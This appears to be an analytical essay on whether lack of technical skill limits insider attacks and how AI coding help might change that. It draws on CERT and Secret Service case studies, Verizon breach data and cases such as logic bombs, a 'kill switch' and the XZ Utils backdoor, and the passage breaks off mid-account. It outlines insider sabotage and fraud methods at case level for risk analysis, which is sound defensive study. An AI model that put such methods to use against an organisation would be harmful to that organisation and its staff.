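# Is technical skill the bottleneck for insider attacks?

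## What is an insider attack, and what would make skill the bottleneck?

An insider attack happens when someone who has, or used to have, authorised access to an organisation's systems or data deliberately misuses that access to harm it. The attacker might be a system administrator who wipes the servers after a row over pay, or a scientist who copies research files before leaving for a competitor. Much of the research on insider attackers is about how employers could notice them in time. Because AI systems can now write software, it is also worth asking whether a lack of technical skill stops people who would otherwise attack their employer.

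If a lack of technical skill is what stops many would-be insider attackers, AI coding help removes that barrier, and organisations should expect more insider attacks. But if most of them can already do everything their attack requires, AI coding help changes little, and a model's score on coding tests is a poor guide to insider risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes concern that better AI software engineering could make cyberattacks more frequent and more severe. But *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls a model's capability scores an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how attackers behave, whom they target and what path they take. The proxy may be especially poor for insiders, who start with access that an outside hacker has to work for.

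### Who counts as an insider

The most widely used definition comes from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University that has studied insiders since 2001. Its definition of a malicious insider covers staff, contractors and other business partners, past or present, to whom an organisation has at some point given access to its network, systems or data (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012, *Insider Threat Study*). The person must also have intentionally exceeded or misused that access in a way that damaged the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information or systems.

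"Exceeded or misused" covers two different acts, only one of which requires getting past a technical control. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, describes a taxonomy that separates them. In the first, the insider breaks a rule while using legitimate access, for instance by passing a confidential file to someone who should not see it. In the second, the insider gets past a control to gain access that nobody granted, for instance by exploiting a flaw to obtain an administrator's powers.

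An outsider who steals an employee's password is not an insider, because the organisation never authorised that person, but an employee who steals a colleague's password is. Whistle-blowers are harder to place. Homoliak and colleagues classify them as malicious insiders but take no position on the ethics. CERT has since widened its definition of insider threat, which in the seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) includes accidents and workplace violence. The older definition suits a question about skill better, because accidents such as losing a laptop require no skill.

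Most deliberate cases fall under sabotage, fraud or theft of information. One real case of each gives an idea of the range.

- **Sabotage.** A system administrator was angry that his yearly bonus was smaller than expected. He built a logic bomb, which is hidden code that does its damage at a set time or when a set event occurs. Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008), in *Programming Techniques Used as an Insider Attack Tool*, report that it deleted 10 billion files and took down nearly 2,000 servers at the main office and 370 more at branches.
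- **Fraud.** A manager in a tax office issued more than 200 fraudulent cheques over 18 years, worth millions of dollars in total. She had helped to design the office's new computer system and had persuaded her superiors to leave her own department out of it. Its records stayed on paper, where she could easily alter them. Nurse, Buckley and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Insider Threat*, use the case to illustrate their framework for describing attacks.
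- **Theft of information.** A research scientist downloaded 38,000 documents containing an employer's trade secrets before going to work for a competitor. Osterritter (2022), in *Understanding Insider Risk*, a CERT presentation, puts the value of the information at $400 million.

The administrator wrote code, while the tax manager relied on the office keeping its books by hand, and the scientist relied on having permission to use a download button.

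### Motive, access, opportunity and skill

Any of these attacks needs several things at once. The first is a motive. Nurse and colleagues list money, politics, revenge, curiosity or fun, power, competitive advantage and recognition from peers.

Access means the accounts, permissions and physical entry a person holds. Privileged access means permissions beyond an ordinary user's, such as a system administrator's. An opportunity is a situation in which someone can use access to do harm without being stopped. Examples are an account the employer forgot to close after a dismissal and a payment that no second person checks. Nurse and colleagues treat access as part of opportunity. Their example is a police employee whose authorised use of a driving-licence database let them sell licence information and later create fraudulent licences. Separating the two terms is useful because employers control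 access and opportunity differently. A bank needs staff who can move money, but it can require two of them to approve each large transfer.

Technical skill is the ability to program, write scripts (short programs that automate a task) or defeat computer security. It is narrower than being good at the job, and it does not include knowledge of the organisation. The distinction between technical skill and knowledge of the organisation has a long history in security.

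*Re-Thinking Online Offenders' SKRAM* (Maimon, Hinton and colleagues, 2017) describes a model by Parker that security staff use to assess a possible attacker. It lists skills, knowledge, resources, authority and motives. Skills are a person's competence to carry out a given attack. Knowledge includes familiarity with the systems the target uses, and authority is roughly what "access" means here.

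*A Risk Management Approach to the “Insider Threat”* goes further and treats knowledge of the organisation as a form of access. A password is useless to someone who does not know which organisation's server it opens. Insiders pick up this kind of knowledge just by working somewhere. They learn which invoices are approved without checks, where the backups are and who is on holiday. CERT's researchers gave such knowledge a good deal of weight even for technical staff. *Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat* describes technical employees as possibly the most dangerous insiders because of their intimate knowledge.

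Counting that knowledge as skill would make nearly every insider attack look skilled. It would also make the question about AI less clear, because a coding assistant can write a deletion script for someone who has never seen one, but it would not by default have the information that nobody reconciles the accounts in a particular tax office.

### A simple model of the bottleneck

Here, a bottleneck is the condition that, if eased while the others stayed the same, would most increase the number of attacks or the harm they do. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a related idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They divide a cyberattack into stages and call a stage a bottleneck if it is a significant hurdle for the attacker, judged by the time, effort and knowledge it takes and how hard it is to scale up. They argue that tests of AI should concentrate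 on those stages, since that is where help would change what attackers can do. An insider may already be past the hard early stages, so a bottleneck for outsiders may not be one for insiders.

For insiders, a rough model multiplies four quantities:

*attacks per year = staff × share with a motive × share of those with access and opportunity × share of those with enough skill*

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, and in a given year 1% of them, or 100 people, have a motive strong enough to act on. If half of those also have the access and opportunity, 50 people remain. Perfect technical help could make a difference only for those of the 50 who could not already carry out the attack.

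| Share who already have enough skill | Attacks without help | Attacks with perfect help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | about 5% more |
| 80% | 40 | 50 | 25% more |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | twice as many |
| 20% | 10 | 50 | five times as many |

If the skilled share is *s*, perfect help multiplies the number of attacks by 1/*s*. The other three quantities cancel out, so this upper limit can be calculated without knowing how many employees are disgruntled. Real help is imperfect. If it gives only a quarter of the unskilled enough skill, attacks double where *s* is 20% and rise by just over 1% where *s* is 95%.

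Skill can matter a lot without being the tightest constraint. In the invented organisation, only 1% of staff have a motive, so lack of motive stops far more people than lack of skill does, even where *s* is 20%. Yet raising *s* from 20% to 100% would increase attacks fivefold, which would be a disaster. The practical question about AI is therefore how low *s* is and how far AI can raise it, rather than which condition is the bottleneck.

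### Where the model fails

The relevant share is the proportion of people with the necessary skill among those who already have a motive, access and opportunity, and it may be very different from the share in the whole workforce. Jobs with privileged access tend to go to people with technical training. Homoliak and colleagues report that CERT's profile of the typical saboteur is a disgruntled employee with a technical background and administrative privileges. Suppose that 10% of all staff could write a destructive script, but 95% of administrators could. Giving everyone that skill would then increase sabotage that needs an administrator's account by at most about 5%. Using the figure for all staff would give a limit of tenfold instead.

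"Enough skill" also depends on the attack. A person who cannot write a logic bomb may still be able to print out the customer list. Lack of skill may push people towards simpler attacks instead of stopping them, and AI help may change which attack they choose more than whether they attack. It makes sense to estimate the share of people with enough skill separately for each kind of attack.

The most serious trouble is that the conditions are not independent. Skill can win access. Cappelli and colleagues describe an IT manager who removed one line from a program that copied password changes between two systems. The altered program saved every changed password in a readable file, and the manager gained the accounts of everyone who had changed a password that way. (He was also the only person on the staff who knew the program existed, so knowledge of the organisation did some of the work.)

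Easy attacks can also tempt people who had not planned one. Nurse and colleagues describe a system administrator who came across unprotected files on a server, could not resist the opportunity, and later cracked the encrypted passwords in them to access a large amount of customer data. Maimon and colleagues draw on work in criminology arguing that brief situations can lead people to offend regardless of their personality.

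These links can make the increase in attacks much larger than the table suggests. In the organisation where 95% already have enough skill, suppose AI help closes the skill gap and also lets some people reach systems they could not reach before, raising the share with access and opportunity from 50% to 60%. Suppose the greater ease also tempts a few more people, raising the share with a motive from 1% to 1.2%. Attacks then go from 47.5 to 72 a year, an increase of about 52%, compared with the 5% the simple model allowed. These figures are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. But if AI help changes motive or access much, a high skilled share does not show that the help adds little.

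### How many, how damaging, how long hidden

So far the model covers only the number of attacks. People who say that skill does or does not hold insiders back are often talking about the damage an attack does or how long it stays hidden, and skill can be the bottleneck for one of these measures and not another.

Murray and colleagues separate several of these effects in their models of cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. They then distinguish three forms of uplift, the improvement AI brings over the tools an attacker would otherwise use: a better chance of success, a larger volume of attacks, and the ability to attack bigger or better defended targets. Across their nine scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. The estimates come from expert judgement and from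 language models simulating experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Separating the effects is still useful for analysing insider attacks.

The administrator with the disappointing bonus shows how skill might limit damage without limiting the number of attacks. His grievance and privileged access did not depend on being able to program. Without code, he could presumably still have deleted files by hand, and an incident database would still have recorded one act of sabotage, but he probably could not have reached more than 2,000 servers. For a person in his position, help with scripting would greatly increase the damage without adding to the number of attacks. In the case of the scientist with the 38,000 documents, however, the loss depended on what the employer had let one person download, rather than on technical skill.

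Skill can help an insider conceal an attack, but it may not take much. In one of the cases that Cappelli and colleagues collected, an IT manager at a state agency disabled a single line of code that alerted the security office whenever someone used a certain function. This took little skill, but it helped delay detection, and his fraud ran for more than two years. The tax manager, who relied on paper records and a story about a family inheritance, went undetected for 18 years. Cummings and colleagues studied 67 insider frauds, mostly in finance, and found that the victims took almost 32 months on average to detect them, even though very few of the insiders used explicitly technical means.

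Frauds that stay hidden longer seem to do somewhat more damage. In the same study, frauds that lasted less than 32 months cost about $382,750 on average and longer ones about $479,000, though the researchers do not treat the difference as a firm correlation. Longer concealment also complicates counting attacks, because the slow frauds involved an average of 132 fraudulent acts each. Just helping one embezzler stay hidden for another year would add dozens of thefts without changing the number of attackers.

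## How often do recorded insiders need technical skill?

Nobody can survey would-be attackers about their technical skill, so an estimate of how many have enough has to start from what past attackers did. The most detailed accounts come from CERT and the US Secret Service, which investigates financial and computer crime. In the frauds they studied, insiders rarely needed more than the software they used at work every day. In technology companies, by contrast, most of the recorded insiders held technical jobs, and nearly half had already left the organisation they attacked.

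### How the case studies were made

CERT and the Secret Service began their joint Insider Threat Study in 2002. They found 149 cases from 1996 to 2002 by searching news archives, court databases and Secret Service files for insiders who had harmed American organisations in sectors such as banking, energy and telecommunications. *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Information Technology and Telecommunications Sector* (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008) gives the fullest account of the method.

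For each case, the researchers gathered whatever police reports, federal investigative files, court records, arrest and mental health records, and news coverage they could get. They traced each case back from the harm to when the insider first had the idea. The files often had gaps, so they also tried to arrange at least one interview per case, usually with an investigator, a prosecutor or someone from the victim organisation, and occasionally with the insider.

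They then used this material to answer several hundred set questions about each case. Some were about behaviour, such as whether the insider had a disciplinary record. Others were about technique, including what access the insider had at the time, which tools they used, whether they had taken over an account, and how much programming or hacking experience they had. The Secret Service supplied expertise in offenders' behaviour and CERT in computer security, so they did not have to judge how technical an attack was from a newspaper's description alone.

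The studies cover only insiders who were caught and reported. The samples are also small once divided by sector, and for some questions the researchers had answers in only about two thirds of the cases.

### Fraud with everyday software

The first study in the series, *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), examined 23 incidents carried out by 26 insiders. Fifteen were frauds, four were thefts of intellectual property and four were sabotage.

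In 20 of the 23 incidents (87%), the insiders used simple, legitimate commands. Two incidents (9%) involved a script or program, and three (13%) involved spoofing (posing as someone or something else on a network) or flooding (overloading a system with requests). The researchers found no evidence that any of the insiders had scanned computer systems for weaknesses beforehand.

One of the insiders managed credit card accounts. He changed a customer's address to his own, ordered a new card and PIN, withdrew money from a cash machine and then changed the address back. Any account manager might change an address or order a card at a customer's request.

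In 70% of the incidents, the insiders exploited or tried to exploit weaknesses in applications or procedures. These weaknesses were typically in business rules and policies, such as a check that an employee had authority to override, so finding them took knowledge of the organisation rather than hacking skill. One insider told the researchers that audits were most likely at the end of a month or quarter, and especially at the end of the year, and he timed his activity to avoid them.

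Most of the insiders did not have to break in either, because in 78% of the incidents they were authorised users with active accounts. Only 23% of the insiders held technical jobs, and 17% had a system administrator's access. (The figure for technical jobs is inconsistent, since 23% of 26 people is six, but the study elsewhere refers to "the only four insiders" in technical positions.) Half of the 20 insiders for whom the researchers had the information did not know what technical security measures their employer used.

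The percentages are rough because there were only 23 incidents. Even if these had been a random sample, the true share involving simple commands could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 95%. Some insiders did have technical skill. A currency trader who had studied some computer science in college wrote much of the software his employer used to record and audit trades, and he designed it to hide his illegal ones. People in technical jobs committed all four acts of sabotage. CERT and the Secret Service studied sabotage separately in 2005.

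In 2012, Cummings and colleagues studied the financial sector again, using 67 frauds by insiders and, for comparison, 13 by outsiders, all committed from 2005 onwards. Their selection should have favoured technical cases, because they included only insiders who had used some form of information technology and left out many cases in which a bank teller had simply taken cash from a drawer.

Even so, 57 of the 80 frauds (71%) relied on authorised use of a system or on a non-technical way round the rules. The 80 include 13 frauds by outsiders, so the share for insiders alone is between 66% and 85%, depending on how many of those 13 are among the 57.

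Only six of the 80 cases involved someone in a technical job. Three worked on a helpdesk and three were programmers. Four of the six needed no technical method. One helpdesk employee, for example, stole from customers by adding herself to their accounts as an authorised user. A lead software developer at a credit card company committed the most technical fraud. He guessed a colleague's password and built a backdoor, a hidden way past a system's checks, which let him collect reward points on other companies' corporate cards. He accumulated about 46 million points and turned $300,000 worth of them into cash.

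Among employees who were not managers, those in accounting jobs caused average losses of $472,096 over 41 months, while those in technical jobs caused $104,430 over 26 months. These groups had only six and four people, so the exact gap means little. But it fits a broader difference between managers, whose frauds caused a median loss of $200,106, and other staff, whose median was $112,188. In these cases, authority over money seems to have mattered more to the size of the loss than the ability to program.

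Insiders often concealed their fraud by mundane methods too, yet it went undetected for almost 32 months on average in the 47 insider cases with known dates. Some insiders altered customers' bank statements and delivered them by hand. One accountant kept a fake employee on a client's payroll for six years. Her supervisor, who owned the client business, discovered the fraud only when she found a large sum missing while preparing to buy a house.

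An insider who lacks the necessary skill could, in principle, recruit someone who has it. Cummings and colleagues found collusion in 13 cases, which they give as 16%, though it is 19% of the 67 insider cases. In nine of the 13, the insider colluded only with outsiders. The outsiders usually bought stolen personal data, or posed as a vendor or account holder and collected the money. The insiders seem to have lacked a way to turn their access into cash, and a coding assistant would not obviously give them one.

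All these figures describe how much skill the attacks took, not how much the insiders had. They are still informative about *s*, the skilled share in the simple model. If a fraud takes only the commands a bank clerk uses every day, every clerk in a position to commit it has enough skill. For that kind of fraud, *s* is close to 100%, and AI coding help can hardly increase the number of attackers. The figures are less informative about clerks who would have preferred a larger, more technical fraud but could not manage it.

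### Fifteen cases of programming

CERT has also searched its whole database, which includes attacks other than fraud, for cases where insiders used programming. In December 2008, Cappelli and colleagues found programming techniques in only 15 of more than 200 cases, or less than 7.5%.

Cappelli and colleagues acknowledge that one of the 15 cases "did not definitively use programming techniques" and say they included it because the consequences were serious. In that case, a former application developer at a marketing firm logged in remotely after being dismissed and put pornographic images on the company's website.

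Two more insiders relied on code that somebody else had written. A salesman installed a keystroke logger that an accomplice at a competing firm had emailed him. A computer technician, angry about a new pay scheme, downloaded a virus from the internet and included it in software he sent to five customer sites. Without these two and the doubtful case, 12 remain, or no more than 6% of the database. Even among those 12, the change to the code could be as small as one disabled line.

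The cases of the salesman and the technician matter for judging uplift from AI because they show that, long before language models existed, people could obtain malicious code without writing it.

Only two of the 15 insiders were programmers. Five were system administrators, and the rest were two technical managers, two consultants, two students, the salesman and the technician. Cappelli and colleagues conclude that insiders can create or modify code to do harm even when software development isn't part of their job.

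But programming is a narrow measure of skill. A person who opens a secret account before leaving a company and later uses it to delete files has done something technical without writing a program. The true share of attacks that took technical skill is probably higher than 7.5%, and the study of technology companies suggests it is much higher in some settings.

### Technology companies are different

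Kowalski and colleagues examined 52 incidents carried out by 57 insiders at internet providers, software companies, telecommunications firms and similar organisations. They covered the same period as the banking study and used the same general method, but got very different results.

| | Banking and finance | IT and telecommunications |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 23 | 52 |
| Incidents involving sabotage | 17% | 58% |
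| Insiders in technical jobs | 23% | 63% |
| Authorised access at the time | 78% | 50% |
| Used their own username and password | 56% of known cases | 56% |
| Used simple methods | 87% | 42% |

The last row is the strongest evidence in this series that insiders often need skill. In the technology companies, 58% of the insiders used at least one method that the researchers considered relatively sophisticated, such as scripts, ready-made attack toolkits, network scans for weaknesses or backdoor accounts.

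Part of the difference comes from how the two studies classify account takeovers. Kowalski and colleagues treat taking over an account as a sophisticated method, and it happened in 38% of their incidents. Most often the insider used another person's username and password. The banking study also recorded insiders who used other people's accounts, but it still described most of the incidents as needing little skill. Learning a colleague's password can take no skill. For example, one of the financial organisations gave employees default passwords that were widely known to be their office numbers.

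If account takeovers do not count as sophisticated, roughly 20% of the technology incidents must still have involved another method on the list, such as a script or a toolkit. The figure is probably higher, because some insiders will have combined a stolen password with other techniques. This suggests that between a fifth and three fifths of these attacks took some technical skill. Even a fifth is about twice the share of banking incidents that involved a script or program.

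The difference in jobs is harder to dismiss, because both studies define a technical position the same way. But technology companies employ many technical staff, and we can't tell whether those staff were more likely than their colleagues to attack without knowing what share of the workforce they made up.

Two other differences probably matter more. Sabotage was far more common in the technology cases, and many of the insiders were no longer allowed on the system. Former employees and contractors made up 47% of the insiders. In 29% of the cases the employer had already disabled the insider's access, and none of the people hired with system administrator access was still authorized to use it when they attacked. A bank clerk can commit fraud with the permissions the job provides, but a dismissed administrator may need skill, or an account prepared in advance, to get back in. In 23% of the cases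 the insider needed neither and could attack after leaving because the employer had failed to close the account.

Skill was also a poor guide to the cost of the attacks. When the victim lost less than $400,000, 80% of the insiders held technical jobs, but when the loss was greater, as it was for about a dozen organisations, 75% held non-technical jobs. The largest reported loss, nearly $20 million, involved an employee who processed health insurance claims. Nobody else checked the claims, so the employee could let through fraudulent ones that organised criminals had prepared.

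Some technical attacks were also expensive. A network administrator who had left for a better-paid job crashed his former employer's email server, and the company then asked him to help restore it. While restoring it, he installed a modem, which he later used to read executives' email and pass information to staff and competitors. The company put its losses at more than $7 million and went out of business.

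The fourth study in the series, also from 2008, covered 36 incidents in government. Most of the insiders were current employees in administrative and support jobs that required limited technical skill, which is closer to the findings of the banking study than to those of the technology study. This suggests that the technology sector is the exception, at least among the sectors studied separately.

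CERT's database had grown to more than 700 cases by 2012, but its later public presentations give no new count of methods, only examples of attacks that vary widely in difficulty. *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), a set of slides from CERT's parent organisation, the Software Engineering Institute, describes a subcontractor at an energy management facility. After a dispute, the subcontractor's employer withdrew access to its own premises, but the subcontractor could still enter the facility. The subcontractor went there, broke the glass over an emergency power button and shut down computers that regulated the exchange of electricity between power grids.

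Osterritter describes a computer engineer who downloaded proprietary documents while on medical leave, then returned to the office and carried out two large bags of confidential material. Officers arrested the engineer at an airport with trade secrets worth $600 million. Osterritter also describes an employee at a financial firm who ran several virtual machines (simulated computers inside a real one) to send trading data past the firm's network controls. That took technical skill, but the employee also copied files to removable drives and sent data to a personal email address.

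### What newer breach figures add

The CERT studies rest largely on cases that are now 15 to 30 years old. More recent figures come from the American telecommunications company Verizon, which compiles a yearly report on security incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers. One of its categories is privilege misuse, which consists mainly of employees abusing access that their employer gave them. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) puts this category at 8% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 7% in the 2025 edition and 3% in the 2026 edition. (The 2025 edition itself printed 6% for that year.)

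Verizon's counts do not show that insider attacks have become much rarer. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the incidents listed in its *Privilege Misuse* chapter rose 27%, from 897 to 1,141, while the confirmed breaches among them fell 10%, from 854 to 766.

The share fell mainly because the number of other breaches grew. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* covered 10,626 breaches of all kinds, and the 2026 edition covered more than 22,000. If the number of privilege misuse breaches had stayed at 854, their share would still have dropped from 8% to just under 4%. Verizon also attributes some of the fall to changes in who contributes data and how well they can detect malicious insiders.

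Verizon's definition of a breach further complicates the comparison because it requires confirmation that data reached an unauthorised party. An administrator who wipes a server without disclosing any data has caused an incident but not a breach. Privilege misuse incidents without a confirmed disclosure rose from 43 in the 2024 edition to 375 in the 2026 edition, which more than accounts for the overall increase. These incidents could be sabotage, fraud or unconfirmed leaks, and the totals do not separate them.

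Many of the breaches are not insider attacks in the sense used here. In the 2026 edition, 60% had convenience as a motive. A typical example is an employee who breaks the rules by emailing company data to a personal account to work from home, but does not mean to harm anyone. If the same proportion held for all 766 breaches, only about 300 would be left, most of them committed for money.

Verizon records some of the insiders' jobs, but not how much skill these breaches took. In 54% of the 89 breaches where the job was known, the person was an ordinary user of the organisation's systems. Developers, system administrators and managers made up much of the rest. This agrees with the older banking and fraud studies, but it is weak support because the sample is small and may include people who sent work home for convenience.

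### Recent thefts that needed no coding

Individual cases can show whether access is still enough to steal something valuable, but not how common low-skill attacks are. In October 2025, Peter Williams, the former general manager of Trenchant, pleaded guilty in a US court to stealing trade secrets. Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits (tools for breaking into devices through flaws in their software) for the US government and its allies. According to the US Department of Justice, Williams took at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, costing the company $35 million.

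Writing exploits like these takes rare skill, but Trenchant's engineers had already written them. According to court documents, Williams used his extensive access to the company's secure network to copy the material onto a portable drive. An employee with the same access who could not program at all could have copied it too, but probably would not have known which components a buyer would want.

In a more recent case, which is still unproven, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026, for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, as TechSpot reported in "OpenAI employee arrested..." (October 2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (November 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. An engineer at an AI company can presumably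 write code, but the alleged act would have depended on access to the room.

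## Which insider attacks have depended on skill?

The best evidence that insiders need technical skill comes from sabotage. In the banking study, Randazzo and colleagues traced all four acts of sabotage to the only four insiders they counted as technical employees. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) ranks sabotage among the more sophisticated attacks that CERT and the Secret Service examined. But technical staff also tend to hold the most powerful accounts, so they may dominate these cases because of their skill or their access.

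### Forty-nine acts of sabotage

*Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which the insider mainly wanted to damage the organisation or harm a particular person. It excluded insiders who were mainly after money or information. It was the second study in the CERT and Secret Service series and used the same method as the banking study.

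Of the insiders, 86% held technical jobs. System administrators made up 38% of the total, programmers 21%, and engineers and IT specialists 14% each. When they were hired, 57% of the insiders received system administrator access, and another 33% received some other kind of privileged access.

The study mostly describes the same saboteurs as the studies of banking and technology companies, so the agreement among the three about technical staff is weaker evidence than it seems. About 31 of the 49 victims were in information technology or telecommunications, and the technology study found about 30 acts of sabotage over the same years. Four more were in banking and finance, which matches the four in the banking study.

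61% of the insiders used only relatively unsophisticated methods, such as entering ordinary user commands, talking someone into giving them information, or using an unguarded machine. The other 39% used at least one relatively sophisticated method, such as a script, a ready-made attack toolkit, or a scan for weaknesses.

That 39% is well below the 58% in the technology study, partly because of how the researchers classified stolen and secret accounts. In the sabotage study, 60% of the insiders compromised an account and 61% used only simple methods, so at least a fifth did both. Compromising an account therefore did not by itself count as sophisticated. If it had, the sophisticated share would have been at least 60%.

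Keeney and colleagues also recorded programming ability for 28 of the 49 insiders. Of those 28, 86% could write code or scripts, and 25% could program in C, a language often used for operating systems. The 86% may be too high, because an investigator is more likely to note that a suspect can program than that a suspect can't. Still, it is about twice the share who used a sophisticated method. Many saboteurs who could have written something destructive seem to have had no need to, and four of the 28 committed sabotage without being able to program at all.

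One lead developer made sure he held the only copy of the source code for an important application. After a demotion and a pay cut, he wiped his company laptop. The organisation took several months to get the code back from him and could not update the software in the meantime. Wiping a laptop is easy, and it did damage because the organisation had let him keep the only copy.

### Separating skill from access

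A technical job usually brings both skill and privileged access. Finding out which matters more would require comparing administrators who can't program with programmers who have only ordinary accounts, and the sabotage study has too few of either. Of its insiders, 86% had technical jobs and 90% had privileged access when hired, so at least 76% had both. Between two and seven people had privileged access but no technical job, and at most five had a technical job but no privileged access.

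Some of the 61% who used simple methods may have needed technical skill as well as access, because "simple" here means simple by the standards of computer security. In one of the banking cases, an information systems specialist logged in on the evening of his dismissal and entered commands in Unix, a family of operating systems common on servers, until the system shut down. The commands were ordinary, but a payroll clerk with the same password might not have known what to type. The specialist also knew where the company's network was weak.

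So the share of sabotage that needed some technical skill is probably higher than 39%. The share that needed programming is probably lower, because a person can download a toolkit or run a scan without writing code. Only two of the 23 banking incidents involved a script or program, so at least two of the four saboteurs in that study did not use one.

### Getting back in after dismissal

Insiders who had lost their access are a better test of whether skill matters, because they needed another way in. Former employees and contractors made up 59% of the saboteurs, and only 43% of all the insiders were authorised to use the system when they attacked. In another 26% of cases, the insider had left but the employer had not closed the account. In the remaining 31%, or about 15 cases, the insider attacked after the employer had disabled their access.

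Some insiders needed very little skill. An administrator dismissed from a cancer research project could no longer open the building with his access card, but another employee assumed the card was faulty and let him in. He then deleted 18 months of research data from the project's only computer. An employee fired from a different organisation logged in with his supervisor's username and password, which he knew because his team shared passwords for testing, and made embarrassing changes to clients' websites.

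A company disabled a software engineer's access just before firing him, but a connection he had made from home earlier that week was still open. He used it to delete files that the factory depended on, and the company lost more than four hours of production.

Others prepared a way in while they still had privileged access. One insider set up remote access accounts in the names of his supervisor, the chief financial officer and the vice president of sales, without telling them. After his dismissal, he logged in through these accounts for two weeks before he attacked. Creating accounts is routine for an administrator, so he mainly needed permission to create them and the foresight to do it before he lost access. Another insider used an attack toolkit to install backdoors in his employer's systems, which is closer to hacking, although somebody else had written the tools.

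Preparation of this kind was common. Moore and colleagues re-examined 30 of the 49 sabotage cases and found that 75% of the insiders had created a route into the system that the employer did not know about, and 93% took advantage of weak access controls, such as unattended computers that were still logged in. In 87% of the cases, the insider took technical steps beforehand that the organisation failed to notice, such as downloading hacking tools or setting up a secret account. They chose the 30 cases because the files held enough information, which may favour the more elaborate attacks.

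A dismissed insider therefore needs more skill, on average, than one who still has an account. But much of it is the everyday skill of running a computer system, and even that can be unnecessary if the employer neglects routine security. In 65% of the 26 cases for which Keeney and colleagues had the information, the organisation had not changed the passwords to shared accounts when an employee left.

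### From one disabled line to a kill switch

Individual cases show better than the percentages what skill contributed. They range from almost no programming to a good deal of it.

The IT manager at a state agency who disabled a one-line security alert is at the low end of the skill range. Anyone who had taken an introductory programming course could have made the edit. He also needed to know which line to disable and to be able to put the altered program into use without a second person checking it, and his job gave him both. He still depended on this small amount of skill, because without the edit each change would have set off an alert, and the fraud might not have lasted two years.

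An administrator who feared layoffs hid a logic bomb among the scripts on his organisation's servers. Cappelli and colleagues report that it would have wiped critical data from more than 70 servers and could have endangered the health of the organisation's customers. He set it to go off on his next birthday, about six months away. He kept his job when the layoffs came a few days later, but he left the code in place. It failed on his birthday because he had made a programming error.

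This is the clearest case in the collection of a lack of skill stopping an attack, though only temporarily. He still worked there, and he allegedly corrected the error some months later and reset the bomb for his next birthday. A colleague investigating an unrelated fault found the code a few months before it was due to run. An insider who keeps his access can make mistakes and try again, so he may need less skill than a dismissed employee who gets back in only once. But each new attempt also gives colleagues more time to discover the attack.

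The logic bomb that deleted 10 billion files in March 2002 worked. It hit an international financial company shortly after the administrator had quit over his bonus, and repairs and the reconstruction of files cost about $3 million. Before planting it he had bought put options, which gain value when a share price falls, so he seems to have expected to profit from the damage. (Randazzo and colleagues put the number of servers at over 1,300, well below the count that Cappelli and colleagues give. Neither explains the difference.)

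His skill let him write code that would run on hundreds of servers at the moment he chose, after he had left. But he got the code onto those servers through the company's standard method for distributing software, which was built to reach all of them. An equally good programmer without that access would have had to find another way onto each server.

In a more recent case, Davis Lu sabotaged the systems of Eaton, a power management company where he worked as a software developer from 2007 to 2019. He began after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and system access. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025) describes code that crashed servers and code that deleted colleagues' profile files. Lu also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. It activated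 in September 2019, when the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop, and affected thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

Lu's job let him run code on servers that his colleagues depended on, even after the company had cut back his access. He was skilled enough to make the attack start when the company removed him and, as a normal precaution, disabled his account.

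Davis Lu hid his attack badly. He named the kill switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts. According to court documents summarised in PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* (2025), colleagues investigating the crashes traced the code to his user ID and to a server that only he could use. The access that made the attack possible therefore also helped identify him.

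Investigators also found that Lu had searched the internet for ways to gain higher privileges, hide running processes and delete files quickly. Even a developer with more than a decade at the company had to look some things up. Any uplift from AI for someone like him has to be measured against what he could already find online in 2019.

### An outsider who became an insider

In all these cases, the attacker already had access, but whoever planted the XZ Utils backdoor started with the skill and spent more than a year getting access. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that volunteers maintain and many Linux systems include. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) calls the compromise one of the most severe of its kind in the history of Linux and cites an analysis showing that nearly 30,000 software packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, used XZ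 Utils.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change in October 2021, and useful contributions followed. In the spring of 2022, other correspondents began to complain to the maintainer, Lasse Collin, that the project was moving too slowly, and pressed him to hand over control. Most of their email addresses appear nowhere else online, and the correspondents were probably fake. Collin was running the project unpaid and had little time for it. By the end of December 2022, Tan could change the code directly. As co-maintainer, Tan no longer needed anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

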